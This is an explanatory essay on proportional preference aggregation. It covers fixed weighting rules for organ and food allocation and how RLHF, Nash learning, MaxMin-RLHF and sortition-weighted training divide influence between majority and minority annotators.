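In a related study, Skowron used real ranked ballots from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, but he still had to invent the issues and assume how each ranking translated into opinions on them. Both studies also count all decisions, not just contested ones.

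None of Jaworski and Skowron's populations has two separate camps of unequal size, but the seats can be calculated for a 70/30 split in which each camp approves only its own candidates. The regressive rule gives the majority all 25 seats, the linear rule divides them 18 to 7, and the degressive rule divides them 13 to 12. If all committee members vote with their camp, the minority loses every contested vote under all three rules. The extra seats matter when some majority members change sides, because the minority needs six of them to win a vote under the linear rule and only one under the degressive rule.

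## One fixed scoring rule that serves each group in proportion

An organization that makes the same kind of decision thousands of times can agree on one set of weights, publish it and apply it to every case, whereas a council has to vote again on every new question. The United States allocates donor lungs using fixed weights. According to *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, published by the federal health agency HRSA, every patient receives points for several factors, and those with the most points have the highest priority. The transplant network inferred some of the weights from people's choices. Valapour reports that this gave 15% of the score to the patient's biology and 20% to patient access.

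Publishing the weights lets people object to specific choices. When the network's board moved points from height, antibodies and blood type to travel efficiency, a patients' group campaigned to reverse the change. In *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation*, the Lung Transplant Foundation complains that the board acted without prior public comment and against the unanimous advice of its own lung experts.

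Other weights are harder to challenge. In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own willing donors are incompatible with them. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, write that the weights in working exchanges are often opaque and that committees set them ad hoc. They instead estimated weights from the choices of 289 people and used them only to break ties between plans with the same number of transplants.

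The alternative is to vote on every case. For food donations, researchers modelled each participant's preferences and counted the model's prediction as that person's vote on which organization should receive each delivery. A vote can respond to the details of a case, but nobody can say beforehand how much a longer distance will count against an organization.

Baharav and colleagues proved in 2026 that one fixed rule gives every group its proportional share of decisions in the long run, provided that the cases are varied enough. This seems surprising because Phragmén's rule shares out decisions by keeping track of who has already won, whereas a fixed rule keeps no such record and gives each feature the same weight in every case.

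### Averaging directions

The standard is individual proportionality. All people with the same preference vector form one "voter type", and a type that makes up a fraction α of the population should agree with at least a fraction α of all pairwise comparisons in the rankings that the rule produces. A type's proportionality level is its agreement rate divided by α, so a level of at least 1 meets the standard. For example, a type that makes up 30% of the population and agrees with 45% of comparisons has a level of 1.5.

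The rule that achieves this is the angular mean. It is the direction with the smallest sum of squared angles to all the voters' vectors, weighted by population:

minimize Σ αᵢ × (angle to vector i)²

Suppose camps of 70% and 30% have vectors separated by an angle φ. A direction between them, at an angle x from the majority's vector, has the sum 0.7x² + 0.3(φ − x)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

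1.4x − 0.6(φ − x) = 0, so x = 0.3φ

The minority's share of contested cases is x/φ, as with the ordinary average. With the angular mean, x is 0.3φ, so the share is 30% however far apart the camps are. When the camps are 120° apart, the angular mean lies 36° from the majority's vector, compared with about 25° for the ordinary average. In every thousand decisions, the minority wins 200 of the 667 contested ones instead of 140.

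If the angles were not squared, the sum would be 0.7x + 0.3(φ − x), which is smallest at x = 0, so the majority would win everything. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (Lederer, Peters and Wąs, 2024) describes the same contrast for whole rankings. If more than half the voters submit the same ranking, minimizing the total swap distance to all the voters' rankings returns that ranking. Minimizing the total squared distance gives the other rankings more influence. Baharav and colleagues prove that fixed weights chosen by this squared criterion approach the angular mean as the lists get longer.

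The angular mean of two camps points in the same direction as an ordinary average that gives the minority more weight than its share. For a 30% minority, that weight is 37% when the camps are 120° apart, 42% at 150° and 47% at 170°. Anyone who thinks that scores are comparable between people and that the highest total should win will therefore find the angular mean too generous to minorities. The loss of total agreement is small at 120°, where the average person agrees with 72% of decisions, compared with 74% when the camps are weighted by size.

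The angular mean is also less sensitive to how united each camp is. In the earlier example of two camps at right angles, a 30% minority turned the ordinary average by 12° to 41°, depending on which camp was split. With two features, the same minority turns the angular mean by 27° whether or not either camp is split.

The result is stranger when the two camps directly oppose each other. Suppose the larger camp wants food to go to large charities, the smaller camp wants it to go to small ones, and neither cares about distance. Their vectors are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The angular mean lies 54° from the majority's vector, which gives weights of about (0.59, 0.81). Distance now has more weight than size, although both camps gave it zero weight. The weights (0.59, −0.81) meet the same criterion equally well, so the choice between favouring distant charities and nearby ones is arbitrary.

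The minority gets its 30% because differences in distance sometimes outweigh differences in size. To the two camps, this looks much like drawing lots. It may still be fairer than letting the majority win every time, but an organization would struggle to defend publishing such weights. The problem also arises when the camps are not exactly opposed. When they are 170° apart, the majority gives the second feature no weight and the minority gives it 0.17, but the angular mean gives it 0.78.

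### The general theorem

Baharav and colleagues prove that the angular mean meets the long-run standard for any number of voter types and features, and for lists of any length, provided the options come from a spherically symmetric distribution. Agreement then depends only on angles, so it is enough to show that the angular mean is never more than (1 − α) × 180° from the vector of a type with share α. For a type with 30% of the population, the limit is 126°, the angle at which the angular mean agrees with that type on exactly 30% of comparisons. Mathematicians already knew this bound held for directions on a circle, and Baharav and colleagues extended it to any number of dimensions.

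The limit is proved by contradiction. Suppose a 30% camp stood 130° from the angular mean. A path runs from the mean directly away from the camp, along the great circle through both, for 360° × 0.3 = 108°. It passes the point opposite the camp and ends on the other side, 360° − 130° − 108° = 122° from the camp. This endpoint is slightly closer to the camp than the mean is, although it may be farther from other camps.

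Two facts limit how much the other camps can lose. If a triangle on a sphere and a flat triangle have two equal sides and the same angle between them, the third side on the sphere is never the longer one. This puts an upper limit on each camp's new distance. Also, because the angular mean already minimizes the sum, a tiny step in either direction cannot improve it, so the parts of these limits that depend on direction cancel when added up with the camps' weights. What remains, in squared degrees, is

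change in the sum ≤ 108² + 720 × 0.3 × (180 − 108 − 130) = 11,664 − 12,528 = −864

The new direction would have a smaller sum than the supposed minimum, which is impossible. The limit is 126° because the two terms cancel at exactly that angle.

The angular mean has no formula when there are many voters, so a computer usually starts from the ordinary average and improves it in small steps. This can occasionally stop at a result that is better than any nearby but not the best overall. Small errors do little harm, because weights that are 5° off reduce any group's agreement rate by at most 5/180, or about three percentage points.

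Options that differ much more on one feature than another are a bigger concern. In the earlier example where each camp cares about a different feature, a 30% minority wins about 11% of contested cases under the angular mean if options typically differ three times as much on the majority's feature. The minority still gets more than its 30% entitlement, because the camps agree on half of all cases and those count towards its share. If options differ three times as much on the minority's feature, the minority wins 63% of contested cases. The results then match the majority's preference in only about 68% of all cases, slightly less than the 70% it is entitled to.

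Baharav and colleagues argue that the symmetry condition is natural in many settings, such as when independent features are expressed as population percentiles. That example meets the condition only approximately, because two independent percentiles fill a square evenly, and a square doesn't look the same from every direction. The researchers also tested lopsided distributions on real voters' preferences and report that the angular mean remained proportional throughout.

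### Why a single batch can still go wrong

A batch is a set of options that the rule ranks together, such as the patients waiting when an organ arrives. A rule with a good long-run average can still produce batches in which one group loses everything. If a batch contains two patients and two groups rank them in opposite orders, one group must lose.

Adding patients doesn't always help. Suppose ten patients differ only in how long they have waited and how much they drank, and those who have waited longer also drank more, in exact proportion. Their features then lie on a straight line, so any fixed set of weights must rank them from one end of the line to the other, unless it gives them all the same score. Two directly opposed camps want opposite orders, so the ranking agrees with one camp in all 45 comparisons and with the other in none.

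Patients rarely line up exactly, but the result is the same when they nearly do, which happens with some probability. Baharav and colleagues use such batches to prove that no fixed set of weights can always be proportional per batch. They measure per-batch proportionality by taking the worst-off type's proportionality level in each batch and averaging these levels over all batches. For every batch size of three or more, they construct a population in which this average is below 1 under any fixed weights.

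The difference between the long-run and per-batch levels shrinks as batches grow, because chance imbalances tend to cancel out over many comparisons. For n voter types and an even number m of options, they prove that

difference ≤ (1/smallest group share) × √(ln n / m)

For a 70/30 split, the permitted difference is 0.88 with ten options, 0.28 with a hundred and 0.09 with a thousand. The formula guarantees little when there are many small groups. With 404 types of equal size, the permitted difference exceeds a type's whole entitlement until a batch has nearly a million options. The differences measured in the experiments below were far smaller.

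### Adjusting the weights within each batch

In *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation*, Lederer (2025) avoids this limit with the Proportional Sequential Borda rule (PSB), which changes each group's influence as it builds a ranking. Suppose a website sorts five hotels, giving 60% weight to price and 40% to user ratings. The order by price is A, B, C, D, E, and the order by rating is D, E, A, C, B.

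Each of the two rankings gets a budget equal to its weight times the number of pairs. Five hotels form ten pairs, so the budgets are 6 and 4. For each position, PSB calculates the remaining hotels' Borda counts, using the remaining budgets as weights, and places the hotel with the highest count next. This uses one unit of budget for every hotel still to be placed after it. PSB deducts these units from the two budgets in proportion to what each ranking contributed to the hotel's count, but never deducts more than a budget has left.

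| Position | Price budget | Rating budget | Hotel placed | Cost | Price pays | Rating pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | A | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | D | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 | B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | E | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0 | C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The final order is A, D, B, E, C. It agrees with the price ranking on seven of the ten pairs and with the rating ranking on six, so both exceed their proportional shares of six and four. The two rankings disagree on seven pairs, and the final order matches the price ranking on four of these and the rating ranking on three.

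Lederer proves that PSB always gives a ranking with weight α at least a fraction α of the pairs, rounded down. Minimizing squared swap distances doesn't ensure this. In one of his examples with five options, a ranking with 10% of the weight should get one of the ten pairs but gets none.

Under PSB, unlike with fixed weights, the order of two options can depend on what else is on the list. In the hotel example, PSB ranks D before B, but if they were the only two hotels, it would rank B first because price has more weight.

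The guarantee also covers only voters who submit exactly the same ranking. If a camp's members submit slightly different rankings, several of them may pay for agreement on the same pair, so their combined budget can buy agreement on fewer different pairs than the camp's size would justify. For such groups, Lederer proves a weaker guarantee that members agree with the outcome on about α/4 of all pairs on average. His more complicated Flow-adjusting Borda rule also guarantees that at least a fraction α of the pairs, rounded down, each match at least one member's ranking.

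Counting pairs also has the drawback of treating the top and bottom of a ranking as equally important. Aziz, Lederer and Sharara, in *Proportional Rank Aggregation with Generalized Kemeny Utilities*, give an example with six options and two camps that rank them in opposite orders. The larger camp, with 60%, ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. The order 1, 2, 6, 5, 4, 3 gives the camps their proportional shares of the fifteen pairs, nine and six. But the smaller camp's six pairs all come from the bottom four places, so if the ranking decides who receives a single kidney, it goes to the larger camp's favourite.

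To fix this, they give more weight to comparisons near the top. If each place has half the weight of the one above it, the order 3, 4, 2, 1, 5, 6 is proportional, and an option that both camps rank in the middle comes first. They prove that a proportional ranking always exists unless the weights rise too steeply towards the top.

### Experiments with real preferences

Baharav and colleagues compared five methods using the preference vectors from the Moral Machine, kidney and food-donation data. The methods were the ordinary average, the angular mean, PSB, the Borda count and the geometric median, which minimizes the sum of unsquared distances to the voters' vectors. Each method ranked 2,000 batches of ten artificial options, whose features were drawn from a spherically symmetric distribution. Every voter counted as a separate type with an equal share.

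With all features included, the five methods did about equally well. The worst-off voter's proportionality level was 11 in the food data and 111 in the Moral Machine data under every method. In the kidney data, it ranged from 132 to 135 depending on the method. The voters were similar enough that the ordinary average and the angular mean were at most about 1° apart.

The researchers created stronger disagreement by keeping only the two most divisive features in each dataset. For kidneys, these were alcoholism and criminal record; for food donations, the time since an organization's last donation and the total it had received; and for the Moral Machine, the numbers of large women and male executives among the potential victims. The average angle between two voters rose to 80° in the Moral Machine data and 78° in the kidney data.

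The table shows the long-run proportionality level of the worst-off voter in these two-feature versions, with that voter's approximate agreement rate in brackets:

| Method | Food donations (19 voters) | Kidneys (404 voters) | Moral Machine (137 countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 1.9 (10%) | 0.3 (0.07%) | 0.4 (0.3%) |
| Angular mean | 2.8 (15%) | 3.3 (0.8%) | 1.9 (1.4%) |
| Geometric median | 0.7 (4%) | 4.5 (1.1%) | 0.9 (0.7%) |
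| Borda count | 1.7 (9%) | 11 (2.7%) | 4.5 (3.3%) |
| PSB | 5.7 (30%) | 76 (19%) | 30 (22%) |

The ordinary average fell well short of the standard in two datasets, while the angular mean met it in all three. The angular mean also met the per-batch standard, but only barely in the Moral Machine data, where its level was 1.0. In the kidney data, its level was 3.3 in the long run and 2.1 per batch.

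PSB did much better than any fixed rule. With only two features and voters spread around most of a circle, any fixed direction points almost directly away from some voter. PSB isn't tied to one direction, so it can give that voter some influence in every batch.

### A low bar

The percentages in the table are much less impressive than the levels because a single voter is entitled to so little. Under the angular mean, the worst-off kidney voter gets more than three times the 0.25% entitlement but still loses over 99% of the time. Even the Borda count, which does not guarantee proportionality, gives that voter more than three times as much.

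Treating every voter as a separate type also removes most of a camp's protection. If 121 of the 404 voters had identical vectors, they would form one type entitled to 30% of comparisons, but if their vectors differed slightly, each voter would be entitled to only 0.25%. The angular mean would probably treat them almost the same in both cases, because small differences barely move it. However, the experiment doesn't test whether camps get their share.

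Uncontested pairs also raise the levels, especially in the original data, where voters mostly agree. Baharav and colleagues recognized this problem and repeated their calculation with uncontested pairs removed, but only for simulated populations with two voter types.

Their test with the most sharply divided samples is more relevant to opposed camps. As the samples grew, the worst-off voter's level under the angular mean and PSB rose roughly in proportion to the number of voters. Each voter's entitlement shrinks at the same rate, so that voter's agreement rate stayed about constant. Under the other three methods, the level stayed near 1 and was often lower, so the agreement rate fell as the samples grew. These divided samples exist only in the two-feature data, because no sample was divided enough to qualify when all features were included.

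The ordinary average's poor results also depend on the voter weights and the dataset. When the researchers gave voters random weights instead of equal ones, its long-run level was still only 0.5 in the two-feature kidney data, but it reached 2.4 in the Moral Machine data, compared with 1.5 for the angular mean. The angular mean's per-batch level in the kidney data fell to 0.8. In two smaller kidney studies, with 17 and 43 voters, every method scored at least 2.8 even with two features.

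Some of the opposition in the kidney data may be noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, collected these answers by asking participants to choose between hypothetical patients in three to five sessions of 60 comparisons each. Participants changed their answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved many trade-offs. Keeping only two features can magnify such errors. A voter who gives almost no weight to either alcoholism or criminal record still gets a vector with a definite direction, and a few inconsistent answers could make that voter look like a committed opponent of everyone else.

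## Training one language model on divided feedback

Developers of language models usually combine people's preferences through RLHF, which has three steps. First, annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they like better. Second, the developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score. Third, they adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Without the penalty, the language model can end up producing answers that score well only because of errors in the reward model.

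Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

The formula predicts an even split when the scores are equal, 60% for A when A's score is 0.41 higher, and 88% when it is 2 higher. It treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared opinion. But even trained annotators often disagree. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two earlier projects. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that when people want different things, fitting one set of scores amounts to preference aggregation.

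### The voting rule inside the reward model

A reward model trained on unlimited comparisons and able to give each answer any score would rank answers by their Borda count, which here is the chance that a random person prefers the answer to a random alternative. The mathematics goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restated the result for RLHF.

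The proof starts from the best-fitting scores, where no small change to any score improves the fit. At these scores, each answer's predicted share of comparisons won must equal its actual share, which is its Borda count. Raising an answer's score always raises its predicted share, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

With only two answers, the one that most people prefer has the higher Borda count. With three, the result can be different. Suppose 60% of people rank the answers A ≻ B ≻ C and the other 40% rank them B ≻ C ≻ A:

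| Answer | Who prefers it to each rival | Borda count | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 60% | 2 |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 70% | 1 |
| C | 40% over A, nobody over B | 20% | 0 |

B gets the highest score because nobody ranks it last, even though 60% of people prefer A. The minority gets its favourite answer and the majority gets its second choice.

This changes if the developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice, which Halpern and colleagues say is common in prominent systems. The reward model then ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. A wins both of its contests, so it comes first.

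Whether the minority wins under Borda also depends on which answers the developers include. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40. A would also come out ahead if the developers added three rewordings of B to the original three answers, because B would win only half of its comparisons with its near-copies and its Borda count would fall to 58%. Language models produce many near-copies, so this can easily happen by accident. Procaccia and colleagues proposed a correction, which Halpern and colleagues describe, that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others.

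Real reward models depart further from the ideal because they must also score answers that nobody has compared. They give similar answers related scores, and scores that fit most comparisons can be wrong for others. Ge and colleagues proved that a reward model scoring answers by a weighted sum of their features can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

Pairwise choices also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers satisfaction by 1 unit for each of the 80% who don't need it and raises it by 10 units for each of the other 20%. Average satisfaction then rises by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But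 80% of comparisons go against mentioning the grant, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers correctly by average satisfaction from pairwise choices, even with unlimited comparisons.

### How optimization enlarges a majority

The third step of RLHF can turn a modest majority into near-total control. Take a prompt with two possible answers, where 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B. A reward model that reproduces this split gives A a score 0.41 higher than B's. The best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(β × score), where β is the strength of optimization. (Many papers use β for the weight of the penalty, which is the inverse.) This gives

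odds of A against B = starting odds × (0.6/0.4)^β

The table shows how often the trained model gives answer A:

| Strength β | Starting model gives A 50% of the time | Starting model gives A 90% of the time | Starting model gives A 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 93% | 14% |
| 5 | 88% | 99% | 46% |
| 10 | 98% | 99.8% | 86% |

If the model starts out giving both answers equally often, it reproduces the 60/40 split at β = 1, but it gives the minority's answer only about 12% of the time at β = 5 and 2% at β = 10.

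If the model starts out evenly split between the camps, the formula is the same as the one for dividing decisions under different degrees of inequality aversion, with β in place of 1/r. A β of 1 matches the Nash product, and a very large β matches the sum of satisfactions, which gives the majority everything. Developers who raise β are therefore also choosing a less equal division between the camps, though they usually think of β as a technical setting.

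It takes more optimization for a narrow majority's preference to dominate. A 51/49 split becomes about 60/40 at β = 10 and reaches 98/2 only at β = 100. But with no penalty, the model would always give the answer that 51% prefer. Xiao and colleagues call it "preference collapse" when a trained model virtually ignores minority preferences.

Xiao and colleagues trace much of the problem to the penalty, which pulls the model towards answers the starting model was already more likely to give. Even a perfect reward model can't prevent this. A trained model reproduces the split in people's preferences only if the penalty's weight, β, is 1 and the starting model gives both answers equally often, which is rare. When they sampled pairs of answers from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, one answer in a pair was usually far more probable than the other.

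Differences in length may explain part of this. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, so longer texts are usually much less probable. The measurements are also hard to apply to opinions, because a model can express one opinion in thousands of ways, and a camp's share depends on the combined probability of all of them.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty for drifting from the starting model with a bonus for varied answers, equal to minus the logarithm of an answer's probability. The optimal model then gives each answer a probability proportional to e^score, so a 60/40 split in the feedback stays 60/40 in the model's answers, whatever the starting model. Their first version made OPT-1.3B produce unreadable text, possibly because nearly all possible strings of words are meaningless and the reward model had not been trained to score them. They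 therefore limited the bonus to answers that were reasonably probable under the starting model.

With this change, a measure of the mismatch between the language model's probabilities and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. These are reductions of 29% and 41% from standard RLHF, so more than half of the mismatch remained. Because the measure uses the reward model's preferences as its reference, any errors in how the reward model represents people also affect these results.

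### What one comparison per person hides

A 60/40 split between responses A and B can come from two different populations. In one, everybody leans slightly towards A and picks it 60% of the time. In the other, 60% of people always pick A and 40% always pick B. If each person makes only one comparison, the data look the same for both populations. A model that always gives A would suit the first population well, but it would never give 40% of the second what they want.

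A second comparison on a similar question separates them, assuming that people in the first population choose independently each time:

| A person's two choices | Everyone leans towards A | Two fixed camps |
|---|---|---|
| A both times | 36% | 60% |
| One of each | 48% | 0% |
| B both times | 16% | 40% |

Halpern and colleagues report two proofs, one by Chidambaram and colleagues and one by Ge and colleagues. Both assume that each person scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features. If each person makes only one comparison, an indifferent population is indistinguishable from one split evenly between opposed camps. Two comparisons per person are enough, under mild conditions, to identify what types of people there are and how common each type is.

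Developers need this information to apply most standards of fairness. Suppose one answer gives everybody 2 units of satisfaction, while another gives half the population 3 units and the other half 1. Both answers have the same total, but the first has the higher Nash product, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. A developer who can't tell the two situations apart can't apply the Nash product. Collecting the information may take little extra work, since many annotators already make several comparisons and developers only have to record which ones came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues also mention asking people to pick the best of three answers, and measuring how long they take to decide, which can indicate how strongly they feel.

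Anonymous data can still reveal some kinds of disagreement. If half of people love an answer and half hate it, it wins about half of its comparisons, whether the other answer is good or bad. A mediocre answer, by contrast, beats bad answers and loses to good ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that use such patterns to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score.

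They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. In one version of the model, the content of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness judgments, and 77% when it was trained only on the harmlessness judgments. When it was trained on both without labels to tell them apart, the figure fell to 53%, a sign that the data mixed conflicting standards. The method would fail if two equal groups of annotators ranked all answers in opposite orders, because every comparison would split 50/50.

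### Other training objectives

Nash learning from human feedback works directly with the comparisons instead of reducing them to scores. It looks for a model whose answers people would prefer at least half the time, whichever model they compared it with. The method is named for John Nash's work on equilibrium in games and has little to do with the Nash product.

In the 60/40 example, suppose a model gives A with probability p and its rival always gives A. Counting identical answers as a tie, people prefer the model's answer with probability

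0.5p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.1p

This reaches one half only at p = 1, so the model gives the majority's answer every time. Nash learning produces a mix of answers only when majorities form a cycle, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. When more than half the population shares a favourite, that favourite beats every rival, so no such cycle can decide the result.

Nash learning can therefore be worse for a minority than RLHF. In the earlier example with three answers, Nash learning always gives A, while idealized RLHF starting from equal probabilities would give B about 95% of the time at β = 10. In practice, Nash learning also includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the minority's answer may keep some probability.

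The argument for Nash learning concerns average satisfaction, which can be high even when one camp loses every time. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, who divide the best possible average satisfaction by the average each method achieves in the worst case, so a lower ratio is better. When people choose fairly consistently, the ratio for RLHF without a penalty is at least about twice that of Nash learning. No method that uses one anonymous comparison per person can achieve a lower ratio than Nash learning.

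Chakraborty and colleagues proposed an egalitarian alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, in 2024. It uses a separate reward model for each group and trains the language model to maximize the reward of the worst-off group. If each of two camps gets a reward of 1 from its preferred answer and 0 from the other, the model gives each answer half the time, whatever the sizes of the camps.

The outcome depends heavily on how the developers scale the rewards. If the majority's reward for its answer were 2 instead of 1, that answer would appear a third of the time, because the two camps would be equally well off (2 × 1/3 = 1 × 2/3). The developers can't tell from comparisons within each camp whether 1 or 2 is right, because those comparisons don't measure satisfaction on a scale shared by both camps. They also need to know which camp each person belongs to, or infer it from people's choices.

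Some objectives fall between maximizing the total and maximizing the outcome for the worst-off group, as on the scale of inequality aversion. Developers normally have to retrain the model whenever they change the setting. In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh describe a method that needs less computation because it turns the problem into a series of ordinary weighted sums. One version combines models already trained for separate objectives and needs almost no further training.

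### Matching answers to the size of each camp

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim for proportionality without knowing who belongs to which group. They want a method that meets these requirements:

- If an answer moves up in people's rankings, its probability never falls.
- If everyone prefers one answer to another, the method favours the first.
- If a group shares a favourite answer, that answer's probability is at least a certain fraction of the group's share of the population.

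A fourth requirement limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Picking a random person and giving their favourite answer would satisfy all four requirements, the third perfectly. But pairwise comparisons don't reveal how many people favour each answer, because different populations can produce the same comparison results.

Kim and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit on the share of people who have each answer as their favourite. Anyone whose favourite is B prefers it to every rival, so if only 40% of people prefer B to A, at most 40% can have B as their favourite. An answer's limit is the share of people who prefer it to the rival it does worst against, and the method gives each answer a probability proportional to its limit. With only A and B, the limits are 0.6 and 0.4, so the model reproduces the 60/40 split exactly.

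The methods respond differently as the majority grows. The table assumes united camps, two answers and, for RLHF, an even start. Nash learning has no penalty here, and MaxMin-RLHF gives both camps the same scale of rewards:

| Method | 51/49 split | 60/40 split | 90/10 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, β = 1 | 51/49 | 60/40 | 90/10 |
| RLHF, β = 10 | 60/40 | 98/2 | 100/0 |
| Nash learning | 100/0 | 100/0 | 100/0 |
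| MaxMin-RLHF | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| Population-proportional alignment | 51/49 | 60/40 | 90/10 |

A compromise answer makes exact proportionality harder to achieve. Suppose 60% of people rank the answers A ≻ C ≻ B and 40% rank them B ≻ C ≻ A. C is nobody's favourite, but 40% prefer it to A and 60% prefer it to B, so its limit is 0.4. The limits for A, B and C add up to 1.4, and the method gives them probabilities of 43%, 29% and 29%. Each camp sees its favourite only 71% as often as its size would justify. This loss may matter less than it seems, since both camps prefer C to the other side's favourite, but Kim and colleagues' standard depends only on favourites.

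The worst-served group provably gets at least a fraction of its proportional share equal to 1 divided by the sum of the limits. Developers can calculate this fraction from the comparisons. However, no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee every group in every population more than 2/M of its share, where M is the number of possible answers. With ten answers, that is only 20%.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, and then on a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. One language-model test used simulated people with favourite colours. Two others used comparisons that GPT-4.1 generated for groups with different levels of expertise or different tastes in style. In these tests, they compared the method with direct preference optimization (DPO), which has the same goal as RLHF but trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

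The win rate in the table is how often people would prefer the result to a random film or to the starting model's answer. The last column shows what the worst-served group got as a percentage of its proportional share:

| Test | Method | Win rate | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | RLHF | 78% | 0% |
| Films | Nash learning | 77% | 0% |
| Films | Proportional | 60% | 49% |
| Colours | DPO | 86% | 0% |
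| Colours | Proportional | 62% | 9% |
| Expertise | DPO | 77% | 13% |
| Expertise | Proportional | 76% | 14% |
| Style | DPO | 85% | 38% |
| Style | Proportional | 84% | 50% |

Proportionality lowered the win rate by 18 to 24 percentage points in the first two tests. Even then, the worst-served group in the colour test got less than a tenth of its share. The win rate fell only slightly in the other two tests, but the benefit was clear only for style. GPT-4.1 judged which group each answer suited, which added errors.

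No method can guarantee every group some share and also always choose an answer that beats all its rivals. Kim and colleagues therefore include a setting that shifts gradually from the first goal to the second. When the setting fully favored the second goal in the film test, the win rate matched RLHF's and the worst-served group again got nothing.

Even if a model gives each camp's answer exactly in proportion to the camp's size, a person who asks a question once gets only one camp's answer, chosen at random. Some researchers prefer to train several reward models and offer several answers together.

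### Changing who gives the feedback

The people who compare a model's answers may not resemble the people who will use it. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, address this with sortition, the kind of lottery used to select members of citizens' assemblies. They drew a panel of 145 from 1,394 people in PRISM, a public dataset that records annotators' backgrounds. The panel roughly matched the US adult population in age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status, and they trained a model only on its choices. A second method kept everyone's choices but weighted them by each person's chance of being selected for the panel.

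Sortition corrects the mix of annotators but does not change how training merges their answers. Suppose the population is split 60/40 but the annotators are split 80/20. A good panel brings the data back to 60/40 if its demographic quotas capture the difference in opinion. Sana and colleagues train with DPO at a setting equivalent to β = 10. At that setting, if training reached its theoretical optimum from an even start, the minority's answer would appear about 2% of the time with the correction and about one time in a million without it. The correction would therefore make little practical difference to the minority. Sortition matters far more when most annotators hold the population's minority view, because correcting the mix then changes which answer wins.

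Sana and colleagues tested their models on 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. They generated 3,000 questions and had GPT-5.2 rank the models' answers by how well they followed the principles. With the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, the version trained on everyone lost to the panel-trained version 61.8% of the time, but to the weighted version only 52.0% of the time.

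Better representation doesn't easily explain the gap between these two results. Sana and colleagues prove that weighting has the same objective as the panel method averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw. They trained on only one panel, whose members may have happened to suit the test. The panel version also went through a much smaller dataset many more times, although the methods ranked the same when the researchers shortened its training. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States. The principles came from a public vote, so following them more closely doesn't show that minorities did better.

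In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues varied whose feedback they used and how they combined it. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Each person rated five answers, and most answers had about three raters. Raters disagreed in 85% of cases.

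The researchers then trained seven language models on feedback from different groups, using equal numbers of ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and the difference between models trained on White and Black raters' feedback was similar. Training on women's ratings produced toxicity scores about 3 points lower than training on men's. So a model's behaviour depends on whose feedback developers use, though these effects are modest.

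The way of handling disagreement had a larger effect:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| The first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Training on every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than training on the majority vote. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views. But their result is limited evidence about how minorities fare, because the outcome was toxicity as scored by GPT-4o-mini, and a less toxic model doesn't necessarily give each group its share of influence. A group that finds the original answers harmless might consider the change a loss.

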